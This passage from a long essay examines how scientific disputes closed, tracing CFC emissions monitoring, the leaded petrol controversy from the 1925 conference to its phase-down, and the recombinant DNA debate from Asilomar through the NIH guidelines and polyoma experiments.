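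It is still settled that CFCs destroy ozone, but people can be right about a danger and wrong in their forecasts about the remedy, and finding that out takes continued measurement. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although they should have been falling slowly as old foams and equipment leaked what was left in them. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Official production reports had given no sign of the increase. There is now a similar gap for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose concentration in the air doesn't match what countries report.

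The ground stations that detect such changes and track the ozone layer's recovery are dwindling, WMO warned in September, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The treaty's members discussed new stations, especially in the global South, at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, but they could not settle operating arrangements for potential host countries and adopted no decision on monitoring. They did agree on $695 million to help developing countries comply with the treaty over the next three years.

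## Leaded petrol: a dispute closed on the wrong answer for forty years

American experts argued publicly about leaded petrol from October 1924 to January 1926. The debate then died down for nearly forty years, while cars across the country burned fuel containing lead, which damages children's brains. Robert Kehoe, the company scientist who did most to keep the debate quiet, measured lead accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from his measurements. For decades, almost nobody outside his laboratory had the money or the instruments to correct him.

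### An additive and its first victims

A petrol engine gets more work from its fuel the harder it compresses the fuel and air before the spark. With the ordinary petrol of the 1920s, high compression made the mixture burn dozens of times too fast, with a metallic knock that could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's General Motors team, which later developed CFCs, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. The liquid breaks down in the engine, and much of the lead leaves the exhaust as fine dust.

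The additive cost about a penny per gallon of petrol. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, a history of the affair, reports that Midgley expected it to capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it, with DuPont as a manufacturer. Sales began in February 1923, before anyone had tested the additive's safety.

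*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes an October 1922 letter in which the government chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. A senior colleague thought an investigation might take a year and preferred to wait for data from industry. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

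General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 the company obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them, which gave it a veto over the government's main study of its product.

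In late October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within days of each other, raving and convulsing. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers fell seriously ill. A supervisor told reporters, "These men probably went insane because they worked too hard." The Bureau of Mines issued a reassuring preliminary report the day after the fifth death. New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned the fuel anyway, and reporters soon found earlier deaths at DuPont's plant and in Dayton. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, counted 11 dead and 149 poisoned by the following spring. Kovarik counts at least 19 dead at the three sites.

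These men had worked with concentrated tetraethyl lead, which the skin and lungs absorb quickly. Their deaths were therefore poor evidence about the small amounts of ordinary lead dust that a driver or a child on the pavement would encounter. The companies often said so, and they were right. But nobody had yet studied the general public's exposure.

### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded petrol on 5 May 1925. On 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together more than a hundred scientists, officials, and company and labour representatives in Washington. He had no legal power to ban the fuel, and the delegates could only pass resolutions. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record what they said.

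Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied car exhaust, made the most detailed estimate of the danger. He calculated that an engine would give off about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. City street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000. Someone who breathed four or five thousand litres of that air in a ten-hour day would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and garage workers would inhale far more. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

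Henderson's street figure was much too high. It implies more than 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, while the EPA in the 1970s worried about levels above 2. He assumed that nearly all the lead left the engine and stayed in the air with the gas. But he foresaw the course of the poisoning very well. In a speech the month before, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had warned that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

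Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, argued that lead accumulates slowly and seldom produces striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that careful management had made entirely safe. A factory could at least try to control exposure, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Her Harvard colleague Joseph Aub calculated that American cars would emit 50,000 tons of lead a year if all petrol contained the additive. He wanted proof that this was not poisonous before sales resumed.

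The companies wanted their critics to prove that leaded petrol was harmful. Frank Howard of the Ethyl corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the nation's oil, and said that only facts, not fears, could justify giving it up. Kehoe, then a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati who ran Ethyl's medical studies, promised that the corporation would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. This meant that sales could continue for as long as nobody had done the research.

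Howard's argument also depended on lead having no good substitute. Hamilton doubted this and asked the chemists to look for one. Kovarik found that the companies already knew of several. In 1922 Midgley had written that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and a few months after the conference Howard told Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, that Standard Oil's benzene blend was equal or superior to leaded petrol. These alternatives had drawbacks too, since benzene causes leukaemia. But the companies led the delegates to weigh the danger of lead against the loss of efficient engines, when they should have been comparing leaded petrol with other fuels.

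The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven independent experts who would report by January. Burnham won an amendment requiring the study's funding to come entirely from public funds. Henderson wanted an explicit demand that sales stop until the experts reported, but the delegates settled for praising the corporation's decision to suspend them.

### What the committee examined

The committee included senior scientists from Harvard, Yale, Johns Hopkins and Chicago. Because they had only about seven months, they decided to examine men who had already been using leaded petrol in Dayton and Cincinnati, where it had been on sale since 1923. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), government doctors examined 252 men over about two weeks in October and November 1925.

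| Men examined | Number | Exposure | Signs of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drivers, Dayton | 36 | Unleaded petrol | Small amounts in faeces; 12% had damaged red blood cells |
| Utility company drivers, Dayton | 77 | Leaded petrol | Practically the same as the city drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Unleaded petrol | Slightly more than the drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded petrol | More again, but no definite symptoms |
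| Workers in two lead-using factories | 61 | Heavy lead dust | Over 90% had damaged red blood cells; some had clear poisoning |

The method was good for its time. One doctor took each man's work history, removed any badge that might identify his employer and gave him a random number. The other doctors and the laboratory staff did not know which men had used leaded petrol. The study included the factory workers to check that the tests could detect lead poisoning, and they could.

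In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided states regulated it. A second conference, with Hamilton and Burnham among those present, adopted the report unanimously. The Public Health Service proposed limits on the lead content, warning labels and medical checks for workers who made or mixed the additive, but it did not propose a programme to monitor the public.

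The sample was too small to support much reassurance. The doctors found no definite case of lead poisoning among the 134 men exposed to leaded petrol. By the usual statistical standard, this rules out a poisoning rate above about 2.2% over two years, but not a lower one. The United States had about 20 million motor vehicles, so a rate of 2% among their drivers would have meant some 400,000 poisonings. The committee also asked local doctors and health officers about injuries and found no confirmed cases, but most doctors of the period could not have recognised mild lead poisoning.

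There were other gaps. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, so the drivers were breathing far less exhaust lead than they would once every car used it. All the men were healthy enough to be at work, and no children were examined. The official estimate of lead in street air drew on an industry test, done in the Ethyl corporation's laboratory, in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine.

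The committee's members knew most of this. They wrote that their sample was small, that the exposure had been short, and that longer use might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They insisted that the research continue and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it.

The best defence of the committee is that it used public money, its members disclosed the study's weaknesses, and its literal finding, that two years of light use had caused no recognisable poisoning in these men, was probably true. Rosner and Markowitz, who are generally critical of how the dispute ended, also point out that the members saw their work as an interim report. However, Kovarik's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* records that many members thought the study "half baked" and the public health question still open.

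The 1926 committee was wrong to permit sales immediately without making the permission depend on further research. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol built in regular reviews, but the committee could only request further studies, and Rosner and Markowitz found that the government never carried them out. By summer the fuel was back on sale. Sparks (1926), in *Ethyl Gas*, a sarcastic article for the communist *Daily Worker*, described big signs at Standard Oil's filling stations announcing its return and wrote that "they had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty".

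### How Kehoe's laboratory kept the question closed

Kehoe argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the extensive studies it wanted should continue at the industry's expense, supervised by the Public Health Service. In practice he ran them himself, while serving as a professor at Cincinnati, director of the Kettering Laboratory there and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. For most of the next four decades his group produced the bulk of the evidence about lead and health, and most other specialists relied on it.

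Kehoe argued that lead is naturally present in the body because people have always absorbed it from food and water, and that the body copes by excreting about as much as it takes in. He claimed that lead does no harm below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. He concluded that leaded petrol was safe because the public was far below this threshold.

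The first claim began with Kehoe's report to the 1925 conference that he had found lead in the excretions of ten men in Columbus, Ohio, a city where no one had ever sold leaded petrol. Aub did not believe him. Aub's group had analysed bone from 26 amputation patients and found lead in only seven. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, said that there must have been a technical error and that Kehoe's results should be set aside. This was a small case of the experimenters' regress, since each side judged the other's chemistry by whether it gave the expected answer.

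The committee's own chemists then found small amounts of lead in ten government laboratory workers with no known exposure. Kehoe had been right about the measurement, and much of his critics' case had depended on his being wrong.

But finding lead in everyone did not show that it was natural, because Americans in the 1920s took in lead from water pipes, solder, food cans, paint and the lead arsenate that farmers sprayed on fruit. Kehoe had chosen Columbus to avoid leaded petrol, and it served that purpose. Still, none of the men had lived in a world without industrial lead, so the study could not show how much lead a human body would contain in one. In the early 1930s he looked for a cleaner comparison in a remote Mexican farming village. He found lead there too, but the villagers cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

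When everybody in a study is exposed, comparisons between them can hide even serious harm. If ordinary city life had already lowered every American child's IQ by several points, two groups of city children would score about the same, and a researcher who took one group as normal would conclude that the other was healthy.

The threshold had a similar flaw. Kehoe based it partly on volunteers who ate or breathed measured doses of lead for months and sometimes years. These experiments could show roughly how much lead made adults visibly ill, but not that smaller amounts were harmless, especially to young children, whose brains are still developing and who put dusty fingers in their mouths.

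Kehoe's evidence therefore fails the truth-tracking test. His comparisons would have come out much the same whether low levels of lead were harmless or harmful, so they provided almost no evidence for the "safe" verdict. Reaching that verdict did not require fraud, since he seems to have believed his theory and had good measurements to support it.

This was closure by capture, and it began before the committee met, with the veto over the Bureau of Mines. Rosner and Markowitz also describe Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official who advised the Workers' Health Bureau while consulting for the Ethyl corporation. He secretly passed the Workers' Health Bureau's criticisms to government officials. He also wrote an editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol, and because it was unsigned, readers took it for the profession's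 view.

After 1926, capture mostly meant the industry paying for research that nobody else wanted to fund. According to Bridbord and Hanson's *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), the industry could restrict publication of work it funded, and nearly all the relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured it. Under the burden of proof that Kehoe had set in 1925, critics had to demonstrate harm, but the only laboratory equipped to find it belonged to the industry. An outsider who saw decades of agreement among lead specialists could not easily have told whether it came from a thorough search that had found no harm.

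### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident. He worked out the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, using the known rate at which uranium decays into lead. Stray lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out. He then realised that most of the lead other scientists had measured as "natural" was contamination.

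In a 1965 paper in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, he used the amounts of lead in rock, soil and seawater to estimate how much would reach people through plants and animals if nobody mined or burned it. He concluded that Americans typically carried about a hundred times that amount, and that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural level. He called the result a "severe chronic lead insult" and dismissed Kehoe's threshold as an opinion without evidence.

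Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish the argument. In 1966 both men testified to a Senate committee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said his long investigations had settled the matter, and Patterson attacked public health agencies for working with the industry they were supposed to judge.

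Patterson's figure for the human body was an estimate, and an expert could reasonably have doubted it in 1965. Later measurements supported him. His team found far more lead in recent layers of polar ice and ocean water than in older ones, and bones from ancient Peru contained hundreds of times less lead than modern ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, estimates that leaded petrol at its peak raised lead in airborne particles to 100 to 2,600 times the natural level.

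Patterson, an outsider, found the error partly because he had a cleaner laboratory, which he needed for his work on meteorites. Ordinary laboratories contained so much stray lead that nobody working in them could have measured a natural level a hundred times below the usual one. Lead toxicologists had no reason to build a cleaner laboratory, because they believed the usual level was natural.

Money and career also mattered. Nobody had hired Patterson to find out whether petrol was safe, so no client had a say over his answer. But some of his funding had come from the American Petroleum Institute, which dropped him after the paper appeared, as did the Public Health Service. Caltech board members with oil connections pressed for his dismissal. His career survived because Caltech kept him and other funders stepped in. A lead specialist who depended on the industry for grants, data and jobs would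 have had a harder time.

### The phase-down and the fall in blood lead

Patterson reopened the dispute, but his work was not the main basis for the American regulations. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, the two young EPA officials who drafted the first health-based limit on lead in petrol, thought he was probably right. They avoided relying on his studies because his results were hard to convert into a limit on lead per gallon and the industry had spent years attacking him. If they had relied on his studies and a court had rejected them, the whole regulation might have been struck down.

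Their first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula linking lead in the air to lead in the blood. Critics showed that the formula was weak because it ignored other sources of lead. The officials then sent seven written questions to scientists and other agencies, and the answers pointed to a route that almost nobody had considered in 1925. Lead from exhausts settled in the dirt and dust beside roads, and children swallowed it. The 1925 argument had been largely about what adults breathed.

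The old answer still had defenders. The National Research Council's 1972 report on airborne lead drew on panel members and consultants with industry links, and lead companies used it to claim there was no health concern. The federal health department also opposed the regulation, partly because its experts reasonably feared that it would divert attention from lead paint, which was poisoning children in run-down housing. The EPA issued its rule in December 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order forcing it to decide. A panel of appeals court judges struck the rule down in January 1975, and the full court restored it in March 1976.

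The industry's position became much weaker because car makers had chosen catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins a converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol whatever lead did to children. The health rule sped up the change by cutting the lead that older cars burned, but leaded petrol would have declined in the United States even if Patterson had been wrong. Its disappearance is therefore weaker evidence of the danger than the blood tests that followed.

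National surveys found that average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. Among people aged 1 to 74, the average was 12.8 over those years and 2.8 by 1988–91. According to Bridbord and Hanson, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Cuts in lead from food cans and paint contributed, but studies on six continents found the same close link between blood lead and petrol lead. The industry had insisted for years that exhaust contributed almost nothing to the lead in people's bodies.

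The phase-down also gave researchers the comparison groups that Kehoe had lacked. In the 1970s virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not compare them with children who had less. Herbert Needleman and others had already linked lead below the old thresholds to lower intelligence and worse behaviour, and as levels fell, researchers found effects even below 10. American health officials now recommend follow-up for children at 3.5, against Kehoe's 60. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, concludes that no level is safe.

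The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a hundred years after the discovery in Dayton. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn it.

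## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium, a set of rules and a disputed consensus

The scientists who first warned about recombinant DNA were making it themselves, and they raised the alarm before anyone had been harmed. Leaded petrol, by contrast, went on sale before anyone tested it, and its makers were in charge of the research. By 1982 most of the scientists had decided that they had worried too much, and the rules they had asked for no longer covered much of the work. No epidemic followed. Historians still disagree about whether evidence changed the scientists' minds or whether researchers and firms had enough influence to get rid of rules they didn't want.

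Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources joined together in a laboratory. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the standard method. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid and cuts up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog, in the same way. The cut ends join in a test tube, and the researcher puts the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies the loop every time it divides. The added piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands of genes.

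### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether SV40 genes would also multiply inside the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, reports that she was close to trying this by that June, having isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that *E. coli* would take it up.

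Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, and on 28 June her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack's point was that SV40 can make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Berg was proposing to put its genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus alone has to get into an animal and reach cells it can infect, whereas a bacterium carrying its genes would copy them every time it divided. If the bacterium settled in someone's intestine, it might keep making copies of the genes for years, or pass them to other bacteria there.

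Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom thought nobody should do certain experiments until they knew more. That autumn he postponed putting SV40 into *E. coli*.

The accidental contamination of early polio vaccines gave some reason to think the danger was small. Manufacturers had grown the vaccines in monkey kidney cells, and some lots contained SV40. In January 1973 about a hundred scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They found no sign that the contaminated vaccine had changed the rate or type of cancer among several million people who had received it. But cancer can take decades to appear, so the recipients would have to be studied again later.

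Splicing DNA had meanwhile become much easier. Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on whatever DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two sources will join. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used it to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

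In July 1974, Berg and a small group of colleagues published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, called for an international meeting, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, to write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force. The group had no evidence that any recombinant organism was dangerous, and they asked for the pause because nobody could estimate the risk.

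### What Asilomar decided

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen them. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they published nothing until the end.

Much of the meeting was technical, and the specialists in viruses, plasmids and animal cells each suspected that the others would restrict their field. Few of them had any training in infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the plasmid working group which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one, and they sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. Collins's idea of a core set fits this case badly, because the people who knew how to splice DNA, the obvious judges of what was possible, were not the specialists who knew how germs spread.

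The British biologist Sydney Brenner did the most to move the meeting forward. Until then discussion had centred on physical containment, which means keeping organisms in with equipment, sealed rooms and careful habits. Brenner pressed for biological containment as well, which means using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants could agree on this way to reduce the danger even if they disagreed about its size.

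One participant, a young NIH virologist named Andrew Lewis, wrote a one-person minority report arguing that experiments with animal viruses should wait until safer carriers existed. Lewis had already been pressured to share some hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. In 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told him of several ways to force him to hand them over, and Lewis sent them the next month. The NIH later approved a memorandum in which recipients of such viruses promised to take precautions, but a number of researchers broke it.

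On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. In Fredrickson's account this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the final statement, which matched the level of containment to the estimated risk and kept a few experiments off limits. Among them were Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such restrictions, and Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the wording.

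The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Participants did not formally discuss a letter from the activist group Science for the People, which wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. As the National Academies later noted, outsiders and some scientists were also asking who should decide such questions.

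### The 1976 rules

An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules. The final guidelines came out in June 1976, and NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than Asilomar's recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), and assigned each type of experiment one level of each. The standard host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been isolated from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories since.

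| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | A laboratory with air flowing inwards, so that germs do not drift out |
| P4 | Work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened version whose foreign DNA survives outside the laboratory in fewer than one case in 100 million |
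| EK3 | The same, with the weakness confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains why the committee trusted K-12. The strain rarely settles in a normal bowel. The approved plasmids cannot move to another bacterium unless a second plasmid arrives and carries them over. A virus called lambda, the other common carrier, dies in stomach acid and in dry air. In one test, someone swallowed about 100 billion lambda particles, and none turned up in the faeces. But K-12 survives passage through the gut, so the committee could not rule out a transfer.

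The guidelines banned several classes of experiment, including work with the genes of dangerous pathogens or powerful toxins and any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. For everything else, Singer wrote, containment levels should start high and come down only when substantial new information justified it. On paper, at least, this was almost the reverse of Kehoe's bargain over leaded petrol, because researchers had to work under restrictions until someone produced evidence of safety.

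The weak point was that the NIH both paid for the research and regulated it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly do both, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued the guidelines and had the last word on relaxing them, so his history of Asilomar is a participant's account. Talbot was also an NIH official.

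### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists opposed it. The city council held hearings in the summer of 1976 and called for a halt of several months to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied the issue. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a physician and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

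The Cambridge board's review was about as close as the dispute came to a judgment by people with no stake in the research. In Miller's tobacco example, what mattered was who had paid for the evidence, and nobody on this board depended on NIH grants. The board's approval is decent evidence that the 1976 rules were reasonable. It is little evidence that relaxing them later was reasonable, because the board had approved research under the stricter rules.

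Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, mostly because the guidelines did not bind private companies, and committees heard more than a hundred witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either house. Members could not agree on how strict a law should be or whether it should override local ones, and scientists lobbied hard against legislation. Several signers of the 1974 letter now thought their own fears had been exaggerated and argued that a law would create a costly bureaucracy without improving safety. Private firms could register their work with the NIH voluntarily, and by 1982 most had decided to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

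### What Falmouth settled

In June 1977 the NIH brought specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria to a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Most of the molecular biologists at Asilomar had lacked their knowledge. In British experiments, volunteers who swallowed the K-12 strain excreted it for only a few days. It had lost parts of the outer coat that protect wild *E. coli*. To cause disease, a gut bacterium needs several abilities at once, such as sticking to the bowel wall, resisting the body's defences and making a toxin. A random piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply them all.

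The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". Accounts of the agreement soon omitted the word "epidemic". Talbot summarized the experts as agreeing that K-12 could not become a pathogen of any kind.

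This loss matters because an organism can make a laboratory worker ill without starting an epidemic. K-12 can also transfer its plasmids to hardier bacteria, and the workshop said less about that. In 1983 Philippe Sansonetti, Samuel Formal and their colleagues reported that they had made K-12 invade cells and cause disease in animals by giving it a large plasmid and several stretches of chromosome from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. Their result shows that the claim that K-12 "cannot be converted" was too strong, but it doesn't undermine the view that ordinary cloning was safe, because they did this on purpose and transferred far more than a single gene.

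Two other findings from 1977 helped calm people. Researchers using the new methods discovered that the genes of animals and plants contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of human DNA would usually be unable to make the human protein. Cohen and Shing Chang showed that living *E. coli* could join foreign DNA to a plasmid inside the cell, which suggested that some "novel" combinations might already occur in nature. Critics replied that bacteria would seldom meet the conditions of the experiment outside a laboratory. Cohen circulated the result before publication, while Congress was considering legislation.

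### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test of Pollack's fear. They chose polyoma, a relative of SV40 that readily infects mice. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they put the virus's whole genome into a plasmid and grew it in a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They also injected mice with the purified hybrid DNA, and did similar work with lambda as the carrier. Mice infected with polyoma make antibodies to it, so a later blood test would reveal an infection.

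| What the mice received | Result |
|---|---|
| Live bacteria with one copy of the viral genome, by mouth or injection | No infection |
| Purified plasmid DNA with one copy, by injection | No infection |
| The same DNA after an enzyme had cut the viral genome free | Infection |
| Lambda particles or DNA with one copy | No infection |
| Lambda particles or DNA with two copies joined end to end, by injection | Infection, though far less readily than with the virus itself |

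The pattern arises because polyoma's genome is a closed circle, and splicing it into a plasmid breaks the circle open. When two copies sit end to end, a complete genome lies between the breaks and can loop out and start an infection. In their March 1979 papers in *Science*, the researchers concluded that cloning the virus in K-12 had made it many orders of magnitude less infectious than the ordinary virus.

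Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that December that the data supported the opposite conclusion, and critics on the NIH's own advisory committee agreed, because some of the hybrids had infected mice. Lambda, which normally attacks only bacteria, had delivered a working animal virus to a mammal. The critics also faulted the wider evidence, noting that weakened strains had survived in human volunteers longer than expected and that nobody had tested whether plasmids could pass to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. They thought the best test would use hardy wild *E. coli*, because a failure to spread from those bacteria would be far more reassuring.

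Both readings fit the results, since they answer different questions. The NIH team asked whether a cloned virus was more dangerous than the virus it came from, and the critics asked whether cloned viral DNA could infect an animal at all. The first question is the better one for setting containment levels, because laboratories were already handling the whole virus, and a hybrid that is much less infectious needs no stricter rules than its parent. But the experiments tested only one virus in one species, with a bacterial host chosen for its weakness, and the critics were right that they could not support a general conclusion.

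Unlike Kehoe's comparisons, the experiment could at least have shown a danger. If the bacteria had infected the mice that ate them, it would have been very hard to keep calling Pollack's fear speculative.

The timing is less reassuring, because the NIH issued its first big relaxation in December 1978, more than two months before the polyoma papers came out and nine months before it settled its formal plan for assessing the risks. That relaxation, which lowered containment for most experiments and exempted some entirely, therefore rested mainly on Falmouth and on the absence of accidents. In September 1979, the same month it settled the plan, the advisory committee voted to exempt most work with K-12. Revisions then followed about every three months, each a little looser.

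### Two accounts of the consensus

For the scientists who had begun the dispute, it ended because they learned more. Berg came to think that the fears had been overblown, and Fredrickson defended Asilomar as a fair response to what people knew at the time. By 1983, after researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over ten years, Talbot could report that no actual hazard had appeared. In 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also found the early concerns about dangerous new microbes ill-founded, although it added that the techniques were not free of risk (The Christian Science Monitor, *Promise and challenge of genetics*, 1981).

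The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, which draws on the same research as her book *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that social interests, including governments, large corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists, settled the issues while the technical problems remained unresolved. In an earlier article she traced the consensus to a few meetings of specialists, including one at Falmouth, that concentrated on the epidemic scenario and gave less dramatic hazards much less attention.

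Commercial stakes grew quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In October 1978, two months before the first relaxation, federal health officials met representatives of the drug manufacturers' association. Researchers' career interests played a part even earlier. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) complained that the researchers themselves had decided throughout whether and how the research should continue.

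Wright's account explains the timing well, and also why the question became narrower as the answer became more confident. It explains less well why the same scientists stopped their own experiments in 1974, although doing so hurt their careers somewhat. It also doesn't explain why the infectious disease specialists, many of whom had no cloning work to protect, were generally the least worried participants. The influence of firms doesn't show whether K-12 was dangerous, since a profitable belief can also be correct. Still, her evidence means that an outsider should have put less weight on the experts' agreement in 1978, because they would probably have reached much the same agreement even if the facts about the lesser hazards had been somewhat different.

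### Britain, where the unions had a vote

Britain offers a partial check on the argument from interests. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in 1976, included scientists, employers, representatives of the public and trade union representatives of laboratory workers, the people an accident would hurt first. From 1978, laboratories, including those run by companies, had a legal duty to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work. Congress had failed to impose such a duty on companies in the United States.

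British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then converged with it as the group adopted a scheme of Brenner's. The scheme scored each experiment on how likely the organism was to reach a person, how likely the inserted gene was to work inside them, and how much damage the gene's product could do. It put many experiments in lower categories.

Wright thinks the unions gave way to deregulatory pressure and to fear that British science and industry would fall behind the Americans. If she is right, the British agreement is weaker independent confirmation than it seems, even though the union representatives had good reason to be careful. The European governments that copied the American cyclamate ban added less evidence than they seemed to for much the same reason.

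### Would the process have caught a real hazard?

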